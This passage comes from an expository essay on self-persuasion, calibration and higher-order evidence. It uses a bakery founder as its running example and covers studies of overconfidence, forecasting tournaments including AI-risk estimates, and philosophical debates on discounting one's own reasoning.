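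This is good evidence that confidence helps people sell themselves, although good news may also have put them in a better mood. In a written version of the task with 600 online workers, Soldà (2020) also found that expecting to persuade others made people overconfident, and that overconfidence made them more persuasive. The overconfidence was slight, though, at less than one extra correct answer out of 31.

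Believing in one's own ability may help more than believing in a position. At the debating tournaments, adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to people whose earlier beliefs happened to fit their assigned side, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In Gamba and colleagues' study, the participants who best convinced the judges didn't change their opinions more than the rest. If anything, those who both won the argument and passed as genuine changed theirs slightly less.

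Even if deceiving themselves helps people persuade others, that wouldn't show that they evolved to do it for this purpose. In Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory, people persuade themselves as a by-product of searching for arguments on one side, and this by-product could still be useful. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Mercier suspects that overconfidence backfires in the long run, while von Hippel gives advice he calls Machiavellian, that anyone who needs to persuade others should start by persuading themselves.

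A founder who follows von Hippel's advice when she asks a bank for money has to keep running her bakery with whatever beliefs the pitch leaves her with after the bank has decided. She could get most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm by writing down her honest forecast before she starts on the pitch, and using that forecast to decide whether to sign a longer lease.

### Using a claim without believing it

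Several philosophers have argued that people can reason from a claim for years without believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose their premises but not what they feel to be true. So a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and plan his defense around it, while believing he is guilty.

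Bas van Fraassen applied a similar idea to science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that a physicist who accepts a theory about electrons only needs to believe that it is right about everything people can observe. She can still use it to design experiments and explain results, and immerse herself in its picture of the world, without believing that electrons exist.

The experiments are consistent with this distinction between acceptance and belief. The debaters accepted their assigned side for about an hour, and at 53% or 54% they hardly believed it. But acceptance may still lead to belief, even though the two are different states. Cohen's lawyer will probably end the trial a little less sure of her client's guilt than when she took the case. Van Fraassen's physicist may be more likely to come to believe her theory, since she works within it for thirty years, but no experiment has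 tested this by assigning physicists to theories at random.

Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) defends a related way of holding views. Philosophers disagree about almost everything, which seems to give each of them reason to doubt their own controversial opinions. Barnett thinks they can still defend a view sincerely if they would be inclined to believe it after setting aside the fact that others disagree. He compares philosophers to members of a team that solves logic problems by voting. A member who learns that her teammates got a different answer should doubt her own, but the team may do better if everyone votes according to their own reasoning.

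If five people each have a 70% chance of solving a problem and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

Self-persuasion makes Barnett's proposal harder to apply to people who argue for a living. A person's inclination is useful to the group only if it is evidence about the problem. If a philosopher is inclined toward a view partly because she has spent ten years defending it, her vote partly reflects which view she happened to defend first. The debating results suggest a real but modest effect over an hour, and nobody knows how large it becomes over a career. The proposal would work best if people registered their inclinations before they began to argue.

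### Whether anyone can stand back from their own reasoning

The ancient Greek sceptics tried to consider arguments without believing their conclusions. According to Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving source for their methods, they set an equally strong argument against every argument they met. Unable to decide between the two, they suspended judgment and became calm. They claimed to live by how things appeared to them, without believing that things really were that way.

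In *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980), Myles Burnyeat asked whether a sceptic could report how things appear to him without believing anything. He saw no great difficulty with the senses, since someone can say that an oar half in the water looks bent without believing that it is bent. But the sceptic also has to say that the arguments on both sides of a question appear equally strong. Once he has gone through the arguments, their appearing equally strong to him is just his thinking that they are, so he has no separate appearance to report. He has to think so, because that is what leads him to suspend judgment. To treat this thought as a mere appearance, he would have to regard his own reasoning as if it were somebody else's, and Burnyeat concludes that he can't.

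Burnyeat's view implies that nobody can follow an argument all the way through, find it convincing and remain a pure spectator, which seems too strong as a claim about single arguments. A trick proof that 1 equals 2, for example, may hide a division by zero. People who haven't yet found the mistake can be convinced by each step and still be certain that the conclusion is false.

In reply, Burnyeat points out that people can resist the trick proof only because they firmly believe that 1 doesn't equal 2, and the sceptic isn't supposed to have any such beliefs. A person can therefore stand back from one argument by relying on other things she believes, but she can't stand back from every argument at once. The historian of philosophy Michael Frede thought the sceptics never tried to, and that they gave up only beliefs about the real nature of things and kept their ordinary ones.

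The founder needs much less detachment than Burnyeat's sceptic. To resist her own pitch, she can compare it with the survival rates of similar firms or with the forecast she wrote beforehand. Without such a comparison, she'll have more trouble, because the pitch will seem to her like an ordinary assessment of the evidence.

### How far the argument succeeds

The argument was meant to show that a person can't count on exploring ideas without coming to believe them. The first premise, that understanding a claim includes believing it, is too weak to add much support, but the second can support most of the conclusion without it. The essay experiment and the debating study used very different methods, and in both, arguing for a position moved people toward it. The students who wrote essays moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the debaters on each side by roughly an eighth. The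 third premise has less direct support. People who had heard about the bias didn't think it applied to them, and debaters didn't correct for it when doing so would have earned them money, but no one in these studies was asked whether their own beliefs had moved.

The conclusion is therefore true only in a mild form. Someone who explores a case for an evening should expect her confidence to move by a few percentage points, which would rarely change what she ought to do. Making the same case every day is riskier. If each pitch moved a founder as far as one debate moved the debaters, from 50% to about 53.5%, it would multiply her odds by 1.15, and ten pitches would take her from 50% to 80%. The effect probably doesn't build up like this, since the tenth pitch uses the same arguments as the first. But nobody has followed people who argue one side for months, as founders, lawyers and campaigners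 do.

The argument also leaves out that self-persuasion can make beliefs more accurate. People move toward whichever side they argue, so someone who leans too far one way can correct for it by arguing the other. Before the debates, debaters whose politics suited the proposing side were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that helped it. Afterwards, this political gap was 1.4 points, and many of the debaters had just argued against their own politics. Hearing an hour of argument may have produced this change by itself, but it did much less to reduce the gap between the assigned sides. The mock litigants who listed the weaknesses in their own case also became less biased.

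This is a reason to be willing to argue for views one rejects. A bakery founder who is 80% sure of success when her evidence supports 70% might come down to 76% if she spent an evening writing the best case that the bakery will close. A founder at 60% on the same evidence should write the case for survival instead, because the case for closing would move her further from 70%. A founder who doesn't know whether she is too confident or not confident enough can write both cases, spending equal time on each, and have her sister toss a coin to decide which she writes first.

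## Records of how often confident people are right

A founder who can't tell whether she is too confident could find out by recording how confident she is in each of a few hundred forecasts and checking how often she is right. Researchers have compiled such records for students, executives, store managers, security officials and prize-winning forecasters. Most of these groups were wrong more often than they expected, though it is harder to tell whether wishful thinking contributed.

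### Keeping score

To measure calibration, researchers group many judgments by stated confidence and often plot a calibration curve, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that proved true on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated person's curve follows the diagonal. If only 60% of the claims someone made with 80% confidence proved true, that point lies below the diagonal.

The Brier score summarizes a person's record as the average squared difference between the probability they gave each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

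Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets seven right. Ana says she is 70% sure of every answer, and Ben says he is 95% sure.

Ana: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Ben: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.27

Ben knows as much as Ana, but he would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. When someone gives the same confidence every time, the score splits into two parts:

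Brier score = (stated confidence − share right)² + share right × (1 − share right)

The first part is 0 for Ana and about 0.06 for Ben, because he is overconfident. The second part is 0.21 for both.

Suppose Cara also gets 70% of her answers right but can tell which ones are less certain. She gives half of them 90% confidence, and 90% of those are right. She gives the other half 50%, and half of those are right. Her Brier score is 0.17. Cara and Ana are both perfectly calibrated, but Cara's confidence ratings are more useful because they show which answers to rely on. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered equally hard questions.

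### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (ranking yourself too high compared with others) and overprecision (being too sure that your belief is accurate). A bakery owner who expects to sell 60 loaves and sells 40 has overestimated. If she thinks hers is the best bakery in town and it is only average, she has overplaced herself. If she is 90% sure that each day's sales will fall between 55 and 65 loaves, but they do so only half the time, she is overprecise.

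Moore and Healy had 82 students each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error in comparing themselves with the other person |
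|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 points too favorable |
| Medium | 5.9 | 5.9 | almost none |
| Hard | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 points too unfavorable |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Other researchers have found the same reversal in how people compare themselves with others. Most people rate themselves below average at juggling and riding a unicycle, and students in one experiment gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

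Moore and Healy explain this without any wish to look good. Say a student expects to get 5 out of 10 and gets 1. She can tell that it went badly, but she isn't sure how badly, so her estimate of her own score stays slightly closer to 5 than it should. She knows even less about how others did, so her estimate for them stays closer still. If she gives her original expectation a weight of 0.1 for herself and 0.4 for someone else, her estimates are:

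Own score: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

Other person's score: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

She has overestimated herself and still thinks she is worse than average. If she gets 9 instead, the same weights give 8.6 for herself and 7.4 for the other person, so she underestimates herself and thinks she is better than average.

The business owners who rated their own chances above those of similar businesses may have made this kind of mistake. If an owner's first year went better than she expected, she knows that about her own firm but can only guess how the others did. She would rank herself too high even if she didn't care about the answer.

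Overprecision doesn't reverse in this way. Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores to which each student had assigned about 90% probability. The true score fell inside that range only 73% of the time, and students were overprecise on easy, medium and hard quizzes. Students had some sense of how much they knew, since those with wider ranges made less accurate estimates. Moore and Healy say their theory can't explain why people are overprecise.

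### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar and logic ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Top scorers slightly underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing when you have done a task badly takes much the same skills as doing it well, so the least able can't see their mistakes.

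Much of this pattern would appear even if low scorers knew themselves as well as anyone else. Imagine 100 equally able people who take a quiz of 20 questions. Each gets 10 right on average, knows this, and predicts a score of 10. Because of luck, the bottom quarter will average about 7 and the top quarter about 13. The low scorers will seem to have overestimated themselves by about 3 points and the high scorers to have underestimated themselves by the same amount, even though everyone judged their own ability perfectly. If they took a similar quiz the next day, both groups would average about 10. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme result on one measure tend to be closer to average on another.

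The 1999 result was lopsided, with low scorers much further out than high scorers. That is what we'd expect if people also tend to think they are better than average. Suppose everyone estimates their percentile by the same rule, starting at 65 and adjusting only slightly for how well they really did:

estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

| Quarter of the class | Average true percentile | Average estimate | Error |
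|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

These invented numbers closely resemble the famous result, even though everyone in this class has the same insight. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the study and found no sign that differences in self-insight explained the errors. The errors were no longer lopsided once they allowed for either regression to the mean or people's general belief that they are better than average.

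The bottom quarter in the table are still badly wrong about where they stand. The statistical argument only removes a reason to think they judge this worse than other people do, and researchers still dispute whether they do. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski reported that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of ability. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this finding probably resulted from how the two researchers recoded people's answers.

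In a response published by the British Psychological Society, defenders of the original finding argue that other evidence avoids the problem of regression. For example, in a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed, and few of those 36 realized it. But this doesn't show that the weakest students had unusually poor insight. Since 62% of the class passed, a student with no idea how she had done would sensibly guess that she had passed, and would be wrong only if she had failed.

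### Executives and store managers

Executives were also overconfident in their own line of work, which matters more to them than a quiz. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centered correctly, they needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

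The executives did worst when markets were most uncertain, although they lowered the bottom of their ranges then. All these forecasts cover the same ten years of returns, so a few surprising years could have made the executives look worse than they usually are. But those who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms.

Wishful thinking about the market doesn't explain such narrow ranges very well. An executive who hoped for a rising market would set the whole range too high, but would have no reason to make it narrow. Perhaps executives want to feel that they understand the market, or perhaps they fail to imagine how many things could happen.

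Store managers made errors that look more like wishful thinking. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets studied a chain of food and beverage stores in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022). The chain ranks its managers every quarter and pays them bonuses according to rank. Managers receive the full ranking each time and discuss it with a superior. The researchers asked them to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. Of 212 managers, 47% predicted too high a fifth, 17% too low, and 35% were right. A third predicted they would be in the top fifth.

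Even this doesn't prove that they were biased. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that most people could reasonably bet on being in the top fifth. Suppose there are 100 managers, and a regional boss praises all 20 in the top fifth and 15 in each of the other four. Each of the 80 managers praised has a 25% chance of being in the top fifth (20 in 80) and about a 19% chance of being in any other given fifth. All 80 should therefore bet on the top fifth, though 60 of them will be wrong.

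Huffman and colleagues dealt with this problem by calculating each manager's most likely result from the company's records of past rankings, which the manager had also seen. Among the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a higher fifth than their most likely one, and 21% predicted a lower one. Managers with at least two years in the job were no more accurate than newer managers, picking the right fifth 35% of the time compared with 36%.

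Among these managers, rosy memories were associated with overconfident forecasts. About two months after learning their rank, the top managers remembered it quite accurately, while the others often got theirs wrong, usually in their own favor. A statistical model that allowed for this biased memory could account for the managers' predictions, but models that assumed perfect memory could not.

This fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people forget bad news in order to stay confident. Confidence could also distort memory, since a manager who has honestly forgotten her rank might guess it from her general opinion of herself. Top managers may remember better because the firm holds parties in their honor. Huffman and colleagues accept that motives may not be the whole explanation. They also found that overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so the mistake may have done them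 little harm.

Investors, too, seem to remember their past investments as better than they were. A research brief in The Conversation reports this from three studies with about 900 investors. The researchers think these memories made the investors overconfident about how they would do in future.

### Experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. He reported in 2005 that they did little better than well-informed amateurs or simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. As Friedman (2025) notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Tetlock also found that experts took full credit for forecasts that looked wise afterwards and explained away their failures, a habit that can keep them from noticing, even after twenty years, that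 they forecast poorly.

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which more than 2,000 volunteers made forecasts about world events. They were moderately overconfident. Friedman reports that events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters, and Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2015 that they were better calibrated than the rest. Luck can't explain much of their success, because about 70% kept that status from one year to the next. If they had only been lucky, nearly all would have fallen back toward the average.

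Most of these questions had answers within a year or two. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer and fall of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters as far ahead as 2100, including human extinction. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they instead paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts accurately and gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

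The two groups ended far apart. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. They disagreed most about artificial intelligence. Hadshar and the organizers report that AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. (Extinction here included a fall in population to below 5,000.)

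According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants. This looks like stubbornness, since both groups had months to examine each other's reasons, but the format was also poor. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another thought that strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds. The tournament also offered prizes for persuading others but none for being persuaded, and about half of the experts dropped out.

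A bad format can't be the whole explanation, though. In a later exercise, people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20% worked closely with people who put it at 0.12% to find out what they disagreed about, and neither side changed its estimate much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

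| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so no single row proves that anyone was miscalibrated. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they weren't independent, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all four, so the four misses are better treated as one large mistake.

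The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, though it still didn't beat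 extending the trend.

These results don't help much in deciding which group to believe about extinction. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. A poor forecast of AI test scores is a reason to doubt someone's view of how fast AI will improve, but the two groups also disagreed about what advanced AI would do.

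### Why an error rate doesn't reveal a motive

Friedman's study is the largest public record of probability judgments by people who work in national security. It covers over 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the statements they assessed were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

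The officials' average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. They knew a fair amount, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but like Ben, they lost the benefit by being too sure. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups Friedman tested were overconfident.

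It's hard to see what wish could have caused this. Few officials can have cared which answer was right on most of these questions, and they knew they would receive feedback on their own biases. Friedman found a cause unrelated to wishes, which is that officials tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were given was true. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with whatever they are asked about.

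A founder who asks herself "will my bakery survive?" may therefore overestimate its chances partly because of how she worded the question. Her hopes could add to the error, but a record of her forecasts wouldn't separate the two causes.

A person can be well calibrated overall even if her hopes bias her forecasts. Suppose a founder gives 80% confidence to a set of forecasts, half of which she hopes will come true and half of which she dreads. If 70% of the hoped-for forecasts and 90% of the dreaded ones come true, the total is 80% and she looks perfectly calibrated. To find the bias, she would have to record whether she wanted each forecast to come true and score the two groups separately. A difference between the groups could have another cause, such as having better information about her costs than about her customers, but it would tell her which forecasts to check.

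The errors in the tournament forecasts don't establish a motive, though it is easy to read one into them. Forecasters who underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology may have believed what comforted them, if they feared AI and hoped for green technology. They could also have made both errors by assuming, without any wish about the outcome, that all technologies improve at a moderate pace.

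### What a stated 90% has been worth

When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. They did a little better in words, since 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true. Here are the comparable figures for other groups, some of whom stated 80% or 95%:

| Judgment | Stated confidence | How often right |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges for facts such as the length of the Nile, in older studies | 90% | under 50% |
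| Students' ranges for quiz scores, before seeing the quiz | 90% | 55% |
| Students' ranges for quiz scores, after taking the quiz | 90% | 86% |
| Executives' ranges for stock market returns | 80% | 36% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasts of world events | 95% | about 85% |

People seem to do especially badly when they have to give a range for a number they know little about. Information seems to help a great deal, since the same students went from 55% to 86% after taking the quiz. Expertise in a subject seems to help less than information about the particular question. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

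The officials' figure comes from quick survey answers, and the officials might do better with more time and colleagues to check their work. Friedman describes a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made as part of its job. Those forecasts were underconfident, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had said. Studies of American intelligence forecasts have found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

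These differences matter to anyone who acts on another person's confidence. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, risking $9 on it to win $1 is a fair bet. Someone who made that bet on every statement to which the officials gave 90% would lose an average of $3.30 per bet. The same bet on the students' ranges after the quiz would lose about 40 cents on average. Betting at the stated odds on the Canadian analysts' forecasts should have made money.

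## Philosophical arguments about discounting one's own conclusions

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable a person's reasoning is, rather than about the subject of that reasoning. A bakery founder has such evidence if she learns that only 60% of the forecasts she made with 80% confidence came true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, other examples include evidence that a person is tired, drugged or biased, or that someone equally thoughtful and well informed disagrees with her. Philosophers disagree about how a person should respond to such evidence, especially if she has in fact reasoned well.

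### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen (2021) adapts an example from fellow philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot called Amelia reads her instruments, applies the right formula in her head and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. Then she notices that she is flying an unpressurized plane at 11,000 feet, where there is a high risk of hypoxia, or lack of oxygen. People with hypoxia reason badly but feel fine, and often particularly good. Amelia isn't hypoxic and her answer is correct, but she has no way of knowing this.

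Christensen thinks the pilot should become much less confident that she has enough fuel. She can't dismiss the warning by reasoning, "The formula shows that I have enough fuel, and that's the answer I got, so the altitude hasn't affected me." She would be relying on her arithmetic to show that her arithmetic is reliable. Christensen therefore favors an independence requirement, under which people shouldn't depend on a piece of reasoning when judging how reliable it is.

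An odd consequence is that someone on the ground with the same readings, formula and warning about hypoxia could be sure that Amelia had enough fuel, but Amelia can't be, because only she has to rely on her own possibly impaired arithmetic. The founder is in a similar position if she suspects that hope has affected how she reads her accounts. She can't settle the matter by rereading them and finding that they still look good.

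### How much to discount

If Amelia should lose some confidence, she needs to know how much. One view is that her credence should match how reliable she can expect her reasoning to be. A simple model of this is:

credence = r × c + (1 − r) × b

Here c is the credence that her reasoning supports, r is the chance that the reasoning is sound, and b is the credence she would have without it. If c is 95%, r is 80% and b is 50%, the result is:

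0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

A one-in-five chance that her reasoning is worthless therefore lowers her credence by only nine points.

About 64% of firms that survive their first year reach their fifth, so the founder should use this figure for b instead of 50%. Her credence should then be 89%. Discounting moves people toward what they would otherwise believe, so it can also make a pessimist more hopeful. If she had concluded that the bakery had only a 20% chance, the same discount would raise this to 29%.

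She also has to consider which conclusion she reached. Suppose she thinks about the bakery on 100 evenings. On 80 of them she reasons soundly, and on 40 of those 80 she arrives at 95%. On the other 20 evenings hope distorts her reasoning, and she always arrives at 95%. Her reasoning was sound on only 40 of the 60 evenings when she arrived at 95%, so r is 67%, and with b at 50% her credence should be 80%. She has no reason to discount an unwelcome conclusion, because in this example only hope distorts her reasoning.

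The formula assumes that spoiled reasoning is worthless, but such reasoning can also be reliably wrong. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), imagines a student, Berto, who thinks he has taken a drug that almost always makes people judge valid arguments invalid and invalid ones valid. If an argument looks valid to Berto, he should conclude that it probably isn't. A founder's hopes, by contrast, usually lead to the same conclusion whatever the evidence, which makes that conclusion uninformative rather than probably false.

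### Whether good reasoning needs a discount

Other philosophers think that someone who has reasoned well should follow her original evidence. Thomas Kelly defended this view for cases of disagreement in 2005, and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Michael Titelbaum have since defended related views about higher-order evidence in general. Amelia's readings and formula show that she has enough fuel, and her altitude doesn't change what they show.

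Logic gives this view some support. In another of Christensen's examples, a reliable friend gives Amelia two facts about who was born in May, and during the flight she correctly works out that a third must be true. Suppose that after noticing the altimeter, she stays 99% sure that the first two facts are both true but drops to 70% on the third. Her credences are now inconsistent, because the third fact is true whenever the first two are, so it can't be less likely than both of them being true.

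Christensen accepts that Amelia has to break one requirement of rationality or another, but thinks losing confidence is the better choice, though still an imperfect one. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to agree that people should lose confidence in such cases, but denies that an ideally rational person should. Because the dispute is about ideally rational people, it matters less to people who know they sometimes make mistakes in arithmetic.

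Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes a belief from the habit behind it. A pilot like Amelia who ignores warnings about oxygen will sooner or later make a fatal mistake, so ignoring them is a bad habit even on a flight when her calculations are correct. We can therefore criticize how Amelia manages her beliefs without denying that her evidence supports her conclusion on this flight.

That doesn't help Amelia decide what to do, though it may be the right way to judge her afterwards. Suppose 100 pilots at that altitude are sure they have enough fuel, and 30 of them have made a mistake. If we advise them to trust their calculations provided they did them correctly, all 100 will fly on, because all 100 think they did. If we advise them to allow for hypoxia, they can all land early and refuel, which delays the 70 who were right but may save the lives of the other 30.

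### Believing something while thinking it irrational

A person shows epistemic akrasia if she believes something while thinking it is irrational for her to believe it. Christensen borrows an example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. Sam, a detective, works late into the night and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner then tells him that Sam almost always misinterprets forensic evidence when he works late. If Sam agrees that his evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy, but stays just as sure that she did it, his reasoning has gone wrong.

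This is a problem for philosophers who think Sam should follow his original evidence, at least if they also let him believe his partner. Titelbaum avoids it by arguing that people always have a justification for true beliefs about what rationality requires of them, and that no experience can defeat this justification. So if Sam has interpreted the evidence correctly, he can be confident both that Lucy is guilty and that his confidence is rational. Christensen replies that people think about logic and rationality with the same fallible minds they use for everything else. Evidence that their minds are malfunctioning can therefore give them reason to doubt even a conclusion that needs no support from experience.

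But if people can have good reason to doubt their views about rationality, they may also have good reason to be akratic. Christensen imagines a student, Chitra, whose professors teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but they don't count these beliefs as rational. The professors are wrong, but they are experts with clever arguments, so Chitra reasonably believes them. She is also sure that her sandwich won't poison her, because no sandwich ever has. She therefore thinks this confidence is irrational, but Christensen thinks she should keep it.

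Sam's partner gave him a reason to think that Lucy might be innocent, but Chitra's professors gave her no reason to think that anything was wrong with the sandwich. People should usually revise a belief when they get evidence that it is irrational, because that is usually also evidence that it might be false. Christensen had earlier defended people like Chitra on the grounds that they can expect their "irrational" beliefs to be accurate. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) argues that this defense isn't generally available, because people can be rational without having the right theory of accuracy. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and measures a credence's error by its distance from the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Her expected error is 0.48 if her credence in heads is 60% and only 0.40 if it is 100%. Her theory therefore favors certainty,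 but she would be foolish to become certain of heads.

The founder can reasonably believe both that her reasoning was wishful and that her bakery will probably survive, if the survival figures for similar firms are enough to support the second belief. But she can't reasonably stay 95% sure if the wishful reasoning was all that took her above 64%.

### Hume's regress

The founder also used her own reasoning to estimate how reliable she is, so she may have to discount that estimate too, and then discount each further estimate for the same reason. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that this process would destroy every belief if people carried it through.

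In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume begins with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so even an expert doesn't fully trust a new proof until he has checked it several times and others have approved it. Hume concludes that we should correct each judgment by considering how often our understanding has misled us before. But this correction is another fallible judgment that needs correcting, and so on without end. He thinks each correction must weaken the original belief, until the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

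Hume didn't think anyone could end up without beliefs, since people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing. After one or two corrections for our own fallibility, the reasoning becomes so strained that it no longer affects what we believe. Hume took this as support for his theory that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought.

The first correction makes sense. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, imagines solving a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost £1,000. If you get such equations right 95% of the time, paying up to £50 to insure against a mistake would be prudent, however certain you feel.

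The regress fails at the next correction. Suppose the founder has put her reliability r at 80% and her credence at 86%, and then realizes that the 80% could be too high or too low. If r is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, her credence should be 81.5% in the first case and 90.5% in the second, which still averages 86%. Doubting her estimate of r should lower her confidence only if she has reason to think the estimate was too high.

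Even if every new doubt weakened her belief, the belief might not disappear. A credence that falls by four points, then two, then one, and so on, never loses more than eight points, contrary to Hume's claim that nothing finite can last through an endless series of decreases. And if r fell to zero, the formula would leave her credence at b. Hume could object that b also comes from fallible reasoning, but b, too, may be either too high or too low. Her credences in survival and in failure have to add up to 100%, so they can't both fall to zero.

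Some of Hume's defenders suggest that the repeated doubts spread a credence over an ever wider range, rather than lowering it, until it rules nothing out. Millican replies that nobody has worked this out in enough detail to make it mathematically plausible. The suggestion also doesn't fit Hume's view that a belief has a particular felt strength.

Millican's main objection, which *Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason* (2018) also makes, is that people have no duty to keep adding corrections. How far you should trust your answer to an equation depends on how often you get equations right, and that record stays the same however well you judge your own judgment. Millican suspects that Hume came to see the problem, because the argument doesn't appear in Hume's later work.

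A further correction is worth making if specific evidence supports it. For example, if the founder discovers that she left her most embarrassing forecasts out of her records, she should lower her estimate of r, but she only needs to do this once.

### Disagreement with equals

Other people's opinions can also be evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. Suppose the founder and her sister each add up the year's takings, and each gets such a sum right 90% of the time. This time they get different totals. The chance that the founder is right and her sister wrong was 9% beforehand, the reverse was just as likely, and there was at most a 1% chance that they would both be wrong in different ways. Now that they know they disagree, the founder's chance of being right is about 47%:

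0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.47

The founder can't raise this figure by arguing that her total is correct and so her sister must have made a mistake, because that would break the independence requirement. But she can use separate evidence about her sister. If her sister was up all night and gets only 70% of sums right when that tired, the chance that the founder's total is right rises to about 73%.

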